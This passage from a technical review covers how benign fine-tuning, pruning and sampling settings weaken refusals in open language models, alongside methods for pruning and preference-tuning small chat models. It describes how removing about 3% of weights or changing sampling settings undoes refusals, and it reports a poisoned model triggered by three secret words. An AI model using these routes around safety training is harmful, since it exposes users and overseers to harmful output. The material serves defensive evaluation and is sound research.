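A hundred examples is also unrealistically little data for this task. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same model on GSM8K as an ordinary user would. Accuracy rose from 25.5% to 41.7%, while ASR rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%. They used different harmful requests and a different judge, so their ASRs are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but mathematics data clearly need not be dangerous.

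### Why would a list of planets weaken refusals?

One of two conjectures from He et al. is that lists and arithmetic share a gradient direction with harmful answers. They measured average cosine similarities of 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about -0.04 for random examples. The signs fit the conjecture, but the values are tiny, and random GSM8K examples did as much damage as random lists despite their lower similarity.

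Their other conjecture is that refusals depend on the first few tokens of a response, and Qi, Panda and colleagues provide good evidence for it. When Llama-2-7B-Chat answered their harmful requests, 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Before safety tuning, the same model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when they started its response with a short refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Safety tuning can therefore achieve a lot by changing only the opening, and training on answers that begin with "1." may undo that change just as easily.

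They tested this by restraining the first five tokens during fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the gradient for each token by a weight

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (p_t / p_t^{0})^{\beta_t}}$$

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the model now gives to the correct token and *p*<sub>t</sub><sup>0</sup> is the probability that the original model gave it. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model moves away from the original, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4. With β = 2, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is 2 / (1 + 16) = 0.12, so training on that token nearly stops. With β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth token, it is still 0.93.

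Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR to 23.4%, while the restrained version raised it to only 3.2%, with almost the same summary quality. On a database-query task, the ASR was 15.4% without the restraint and 3.2% with it. But on GSM8K, the restraint lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

### Harmful outliers without a harmful anchor

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found damaging examples without comparing them with anything harmful. They started by scoring each example by its self-influence, the inner product of its gradient with itself. A high score marks an outlier, an example that would change the model a lot. More than 90% of the highest-scoring examples had very short answers, and models trained on such examples gave harmful but short replies,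 so they added a term to the score that favours longer answers.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples and reported its average harmfulness score on a scale of 1 to 5. The model scored 1.18 before fine-tuning. With examples from Alpaca, it scored 3.47 after training on their outliers, 3.52 on He and colleagues' selection and 1.13 on random examples. With Dolly, the scores were 3.71, 3.40 and 1.21, in the same order. Resemblance to harmful answers is one way to find damaging examples, but a screen that doesn't use it can do as well.

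Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that the choice of examples is not the main cause. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 76.2%. It was still 52.7% when they used the 100 examples that a ranking based on He and colleagues' method placed furthest from harmful data. Two versions of the model with extra safety tuning had ASRs of 54.2% and 54.6%.

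Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to a fragile link between recognising harm and refusing. They found that a refusal signal still builds up inside the fine-tuned model as it processes a harmful request, but a stronger signal in favour of answering overtakes it. Copying the safe model's last-layer activations at the start of the response into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal tokens. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, similarly report that models that take speech as input still detect harmful content after fine-tuning but stop refusing. Roh and colleagues believe that fine-tuning damages both detection and refusal in text models, though Guo and colleagues' results suggest otherwise.

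### Do these results conflict?

He et al. and Guo et al. both updated all the model's weights, with the same number of epochs, batch size and learning rate, but random Alpaca examples did far more damage in Guo et al.'s experiments.

| Study | Model and training | Harmful requests and judge | After 100 random Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, all weights | AdvBench, GPT-3.5 | ASR 13.0% |
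| Guan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, all weights | HEx-PHI, GPT-4 | Score 1.13 out of 5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all weights | HEx-PHI, GPT-4o mini | ASR 76.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA | HEx-PHI, GPT-4o mini | ASR 2.4% |

HEx-PHI is the set of 330 requests from Qi, Zeng and colleagues. The full-weight training in the third row was harsh for that model, lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. Careful selection can make less difference when nearly any 100 examples do this much harm.

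Guo and colleagues also describe a different ranking, which compares candidates only with harmful answers and has no safe anchor. He and colleagues had already found that this version fails, with a result of 53.1% for its lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, almost the same as Guo and colleagues' result. The experiment by Guo and colleagues therefore does not test the full screen. They also do not deny that selection matters, since the low-ranked examples did less harm than random ones in all three versions of the model. The results are consistent if almost any large change to the model weakens its refusals and the choice of data affects how much.

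Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge the screens more seriously in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. For three models and two datasets, they took five sets of 1,000 examples from different points in each method's ranking and fine-tuned on each set with LoRA. He and colleagues' gradient screen ranked the five sets correctly by harm in only one of the six cases, and their hidden-state screen and Guan and colleagues' outlier score did so in none. All three methods were designed to find the 100 most damaging examples, so this test is harder than the ones their inventors set, but a team that wants to filter a whole dataset needs a ranking that passes it.

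Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning moves a model's weights steadily in the direction that training on harmful data would move them. Their score measures how far each example pushes the weights in that direction, minus how far it pushes them in the direction of safety tuning. He and colleagues use a similar subtraction, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues take the directions from complete training runs on thousands of examples instead of from ten anchors. The score gave the right order in 10 of 12 tests. To compute it, the team must first train a harmful model and a safe one.

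Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that He and colleagues' Alpaca selection did little harm to three newer models. After training on it, the models' average harmfulness scores on AdvBench were between 1.04 and 1.59 out of 5, compared with 1.00 to 1.13 after training on ordinary data. The researchers attribute damage to examples that teach a model to answer requests it would have refused, even harmless ones. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 2% of the requests in He and colleagues' selection. Wang, Hu and colleagues reworded harmless requests so that the models refused more of them, and kept the harmless answers. Training on these examples raised the scores to between 2.08 and 2.82. A team whose legitimate questions sound dangerous, such as one at a hospital or security firm, may have data like this without intending it.

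### What a team can do

Before training, a team should rank its data and read the top examples. The gradient score from He and colleagues, used with both anchors, is a reasonable way to choose what to read, but later results are too mixed to justify using it as an automatic cut-off. The team should look for large groups of answers that start with a list number, are just a number, or are only a word or two long. It is also worth running the untuned model on the training requests to see which ones it refuses. A content filter can't replace these checks, because it looks for harmful text. When Wang, Hu and colleagues tried Llama Guard, a widely used filter, on He and colleagues' 100 Alpaca examples, it flagged none of them.

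The evidence for removing risky examples is indirect, because He and colleagues trained on the 100 lowest-ranked examples rather than dropping the riskiest few and training on everything else. Roh and colleagues report that training speech models on the examples furthest from harmful content kept the attack success rate close to zero. But the similarity that predicted harm was in what the speaker said for one model and in how the recording sounded for another.

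Several studies support mixing in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250 of them to Alpaca to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst score fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, compared with 5.5% for the original model. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1%. Guan and colleagues found that even five safety examples reduced the harm from their outliers, and that explicit refusals worked better than neutral answers. Guo and colleagues instead repaired the model afterwards. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did the same after training on 5,000. A model that refuses too much would also score 0%, so the team should check that it still answers harmless questions.

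The training method can help too. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA kept the ASR at 2.4% after 100 examples, though it reached 44.8% after 5,000. The restraint on opening tokens is promising if the team controls the training code. Developers may eventually supply models whose refusals are harder to weaken. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a form of preference tuning that suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. Those measurements show how far into a response the safety training reaches, but not whether it survives later fine-tuning.

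Whatever else it does, the team should retest refusals after every fine-tuning run, using the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) that the product will use. It should run the same test on the untuned model and, if it can, repeat the training with several random seeds, because He and colleagues' results on Dolly varied by 17 points between seeds. Ordinary quality checks will not reveal weakened refusals. One of Wang, Hu and colleagues' weakened models refused 3.5% of everyday requests, compared with 3.0% before training. Even a good retest cannot show that data from an untrusted source is safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues built a model that gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2% of harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included three secret words.

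## Building a small chat model cheaply and checking its refusals

A team with little money can make a small chat model by cutting down a larger open one, training it further and tuning it on preference data. The team can then test whether the model refuses harmful requests. Xia has worked on each of these steps.

### Pruning a model to a chosen shape

A language model is a stack of attention layers, whose heads gather information from other tokens, and feed-forward layers, whose units process each token separately. Structured pruning removes whole parts of a network, such as layers or attention heads, to make the model smaller and faster. Sparse pruning instead sets scattered individual weights to zero, which usually preserves more of the model's ability but gives little speed-up on ordinary chips.

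*Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (Xia, Zhong and Chen, 2022) introduces CoFi, a method that learns during training which parts of a model to remove. CoFi multiplies the output of each part by a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and a mask of 0 deletes the part. Some masks cover whole layers, and others cover single heads, units or entries of the hidden state. A weight is kept only if every mask covering it is nonzero. Training adjusts the masks and the weights together until the model reaches a target size. Training also uses distillation, which teaches the shrinking model to reproduce the original's predictions and hidden states.

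CoFi could delete an attention layer by deleting all its heads one by one, but this rarely happens, so the masks over whole layers matter for speed. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, models with 95% of their weights removed scored 80.6 with or without layer masks, but the masks increased their speed from 8.4 to 12.1 times that of the original model.

The original model, BERT-base, scored 84.8. CoFi needed at most 20 GPU-hours per task, while TinyBERT, a small model trained by distillation alone, needed about 350 and scored 78.8. The paper says that CoFi keeps more than 90% of the accuracy on every dataset, but its own results show a drop from 61.2 to 35.6 on CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar.

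CoFi makes a model for a single task, and its layers end up with different numbers of heads, which slows the model down. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, adapted the masks to produce general-purpose models with a regular shape fixed in advance. They started from Llama-2-7B and copied the target shapes from existing small models. For the 2.7-billion-weight version, each layer had to go from 32 heads to 20. The training loss includes a penalty for missing the target:

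$$\lambda\left(\sum z - 20\right) + \phi\left(\sum z - 20\right)^2$$

Here Σ*z* is the sum of the head masks in a layer, and λ and φ are Lagrange multipliers, which weight the penalty and change during training. If the masks sum to 23 and the target is 20, with λ at 0.1 and φ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75. Training adjusts the masks to lower the total loss but adjusts λ and φ to raise it, so the penalty for extra heads grows until the layer has 20. Similar penalties control the number of layers and their widths.

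Because of its regular shape, the 2.7-billion-weight model ran at 43 tokens per second, compared with 37 for a CoFi model of the same size. Its perplexity after pruning was worse, at 7.7 compared with 7.0, but training on about half a billion more tokens would make up the difference.

### Continued pretraining with dynamic batch loading

Pruning damages the model, and most of the training goes into repairing it. Xia and colleagues used 0.4 billion tokens for pruning and 50 billion for continued pretraining, using RedPajama, a public collection of text from seven domains. The pruned model recovered faster in some domains than in others. Its loss on GitHub code soon fell below the target, while its loss on C4, a collection of web pages, stayed well above it.

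Dynamic batch loading corrects this by drawing more data from the domains that lag behind. At regular intervals, it measures the loss ℓ on held-out text from each domain, compares it with a reference loss, and updates the domain's share *w* of the training data:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\Delta_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\Delta_j}}, \qquad \Delta_i = \max(\ell_i - \ell_i^{\text{ref}},\ 0)$$

Suppose there are only two domains, each supplying half the data. C4 has a loss of 2.425 and a reference loss of 2.125, so its Δ is 0.3. GitHub's loss is already below its reference, so its Δ is 0. Since *e*<sup>0.3</sup> is 1.35, the unscaled shares are 0.675 for C4 and 0.5 for GitHub. Dividing each by their sum gives C4 57% of the next batches and GitHub 43%. In the real run, C4 supplied 49.2% of the data, compared with 15% in the original collection.

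The reference is the loss that a Llama 2 model of the target size would probably have reached if Meta had trained one. The team estimated it by fitting a curve to the losses of the three existing Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The curve has three unknown constants, so it fits three points perfectly even if it is wrong. This matters little in practice, because using the 7-billion-weight model's losses as the reference gave only slightly worse results.

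The table compares the pruned models with open models of the time, on an average of 11 tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 300 billion | 48.9 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 3 trillion | 50.0 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 50 billion | 51.0 |
| INCITE-Base-3B | 800 billion | 54.7 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 | 1 trillion | 55.7 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 50 billion | 56.7 |
| Llama-2-7B (the source) | 2 trillion | 64.6 |

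Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B matched OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 with about 3% of that model's training budget. At the speeds reported in the paper, the whole process takes roughly 3,000 GPU-hours, including about 60 for pruning. These figures exclude Meta's training of Llama-2-7B.

The averages obscure large drops on some tests. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the 2.7-billion-weight model scored 26.4, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, while its source model scored 46.6. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the score fell from 13.7 to 2.4. Dynamic batch loading may also have made the model worse at coding, since a good loss did not guarantee the skill, as with LESS. The loss on code recovered quickly, so GitHub's share of the data dropped from 4.5% to 0.8%, and the model solved only 4.9% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 10.4% for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2.

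### Does pruning beat training from scratch?

Xia's comparison used models that other groups had trained on different data. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version in *Small LLMs*. They trained a model with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 design on 200 billion tokens, removed half its weights and retrained it on 50 billion more. They then trained models of the same pruned shapes from random weights, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The scores are averages over eight tests.

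| Pruning method | From scratch, 50 billion | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared LLaMA | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| FLAP | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Minitron, removing layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron, narrowing layers | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Wanda (sparse) | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

Pruning did much better than training from scratch when both had 50 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch overtakes structured pruning when it gets all 250 billion, but this holds only for the two Minitron methods. Sheared LLaMA kept a lead of 0.6 points, which is too small to mean much. Matching tokens also favors pruning, because most of its tokens went through a model about twice the size.

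The 50-billion comparison is the relevant one for a team that can download the large model free. The 250-billion comparison matters to a company that would have to train both models. Li, Du and colleagues say in *IDEA Prune* that earlier research often ignored the cost of training both.

It is less clear how much of a model to cut. When Xu and colleagues pruned with Minitron, the advantage over training from scratch on 50 billion tokens shrank as they removed more weights, and nearly vanished at 81%. Xia also removed about 81% of her source model's weights to make her 1.3-billion-weight model, yet it beat TinyLlama, which had trained on 60 times as many tokens. Her source model had trained on ten times as much text as theirs, which may explain the difference. *SlimQwen* (2026) also found that heavily pruned mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, were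 a strong starting point for further pretraining.

A team should also check whether a good small model already exists. Xia and colleagues say such a model may be a better starting point than a pruned one if it performs nearly as well as the large model being pruned. Their pruned model overtook INCITE-Base-3B when both were trained further, but they acknowledge that their training settings for INCITE may have been poor.

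### Preference tuning with SimPO

The pruned model still only continues text, so it needs instruction tuning and then, usually, preference tuning. The standard method for learning from a fixed set of preference pairs is DPO (direct preference optimization). It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before preference tuning, called the reference model, and rewards a response according to how much more likely it has become. For a preferred response *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected response *y*<sub>l</sub>, the loss is

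$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model gives to the whole response, β sets the scale, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that the reference model plays no part when the finished model writes. A chat model tends to produce text with a high average log-probability per token, so they made this average the reward:

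$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, |*y*|, keeps long responses from scoring lower just because their probabilities are products of more terms. The target margin γ is the amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected one's.

Take the question about Princeton's mascot, with invented numbers.

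| | Tiger answer (preferred) | Squirrel answer (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 5 |
| Log-probability, reference model | -12 | -4 |
| Log-probability, model in training | -9 | -4 |
| Average per token, model in training | -0.9 | -0.8 |

Under DPO, the tiger answer has gained 3 and the squirrel answer nothing, so the pair is already in the right order. But the model still gives the squirrel answer a higher probability per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO gives the answers rewards of -1.8 and -1.6. The difference is -0.2. Subtracting the margin gives -1.2, and the loss is 1.46. If training moves the average log-probabilities to -0.6 and -1.2, the difference becomes 1.2, which exceeds the margin, and the loss falls to 0.60. In real data, almost half of the training pairs that DPO had put in the right order had the wrong order by average log-probability.

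Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. It also removed an explicit limit on the model's drift. Meng and colleagues found little drift with a small learning rate and varied data, but they warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its writing gets worse. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) similarly notes that SimPO has only β and the margin to limit drift.

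They tested SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The table shows the win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, and accuracy on GSM8K. Before this stage, the "base" models had only been instruction-tuned on public data, while the "instruct" models were the developers' own chat versions.

| Starting model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, SimPO | GSM8K before | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, SimPO |
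|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

Averaging over length matters more than the margin. Without averaging, the first model's win rate fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Without the margin, the win rate fell to 16.8.

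Automatic judges can exaggerate such gains. The team's best model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, had a win rate of 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for a later version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, it ranked 25th. That was still higher than the original Gemma, which ranked 36th, and it was the highest rank of any model with fewer than ten billion weights.

The drop in math performance is serious, and Meng and colleagues list it as a limitation. It happens possibly because SimPO can widen the gap in likelihood between two answers without making the right one more likely, which is a problem when the answers differ by a single digit. Another group fixed this in its own method by adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers, but Meng and colleagues did not test that with SimPO. They also say that SimPO does not explicitly address safety or honesty,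 and that its preference data mostly concerns helpfulness.

Later papers reach different conclusions about SimPO, which matters for small models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, recommends it as the default for most developers, though it also cites evidence that better preference data helps more than a better algorithm. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found SimPO the best of five methods at seven billion weights, with 85.8% accuracy against 83.9% for DPO. At three billion, SimPO came last with 6.9%, below the untuned model, while DPO reached 14.4% and plain fine-tuning 18.4%. The gap between the two sizes is so large that something besides size may be involved, such as the format of the answers. The original SimPO paper tested no model smaller than seven billion weights, so a team with a pruned model of one to three billion should compare SimPO with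 DPO and plain fine-tuning before choosing.

### How little of a model its refusals depend on

Nothing in this recipe reliably trains the model to refuse. Llama-2-7B is a pretrained model without safety tuning, and the preference data is about helpfulness. The team has to add refusal examples, either during instruction tuning or as preference pairs, and then test how reliably the model refuses.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues, including Xia, used pruning to find which weights refusals depend on in Llama 2's chat models. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient and ignoring the sign. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero, using the same straight-line approximation as LESS. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. They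 scored the weights separately on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary instructions, then looked for weights that mattered a lot for the refusals but not for the rest.

These made up about 3% of the weights. Removing them raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0 to over 90%. In a second analysis, which split each weight matrix into up to 4,096 simple components called ranks, refusals depended on about 2.5% of the ranks.

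The paper says that removing these weights does little harm to the model's other abilities, which is somewhat generous. Average accuracy on six tests started at 0.58, and the team counted anything above 0.5 as acceptable. Three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. A fall to 0.5 would erase more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The evidence from ranks is clearer because one edit raised the ASR to 71% and left accuracy at 0.58.

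Wei and colleagues froze these few weights while fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model on harmless examples from Alpaca, to see whether this would protect its refusals.

| Share of weights frozen | ASR, 10 examples (%) | ASR, 50 examples (%) | ASR, 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing weights helped only with ten examples, and even then only freezing about half of them made a large difference. The attack success rates without freezing are far above He and colleagues' figure for random Alpaca examples, probably because the judge was a list of refusal phrases and the training settings were different.

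They attribute the failure to fine-tuning building new routes through the unfrozen weights, bypassing the frozen ones. They did not test this directly, but it fits Guo and colleagues' account of competing signals, because freezing can preserve the signal to refuse while the signal to answer still grows.

A team that prunes a model after safety tuning should test its refusals again, because removing a few per cent of the weights can destroy refusals while barely changing ordinary test scores. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered least for refusals, the model became slightly harder to jailbreak, but removing weights at random made it less safe.

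### Testing refusals under more than one sampling setting

Sampling settings control how software picks each token from the model's probabilities, such as whether it always takes the most likely token or sometimes takes a less likely one. In a 2024 ICLR paper, Yangsibo Huang, Xia and colleagues showed that open models which refused harmful requests under one setting often answered them under another, with no change to the weights or the request. This is probably partly because a different choice among the first few tokens can turn a refusal into an answer. They proposed addressing this with safety training on responses generated under many different settings. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a defence in the sampling step itself, meant to keep refusals stable when the settings change.

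Testing a model's refusals under only one setting can miss damage. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, removing less than 1% of the weights was enough to undermine refusals when the testers also manipulated the sampling or added adversarial text to the request.

An ASR therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so a team should report the settings with it. If the team runs the model on its own servers, it can fix the settings and test mainly those. If it releases the weights, users can choose any settings, so the highest ASR across a wide range of settings is the one that matters. The team should also generate several responses to each request. A model that answers a harmful request 2% of the time will usually pass a test with one response, but someone who asks 20 times has a 33% chance of getting an answer.
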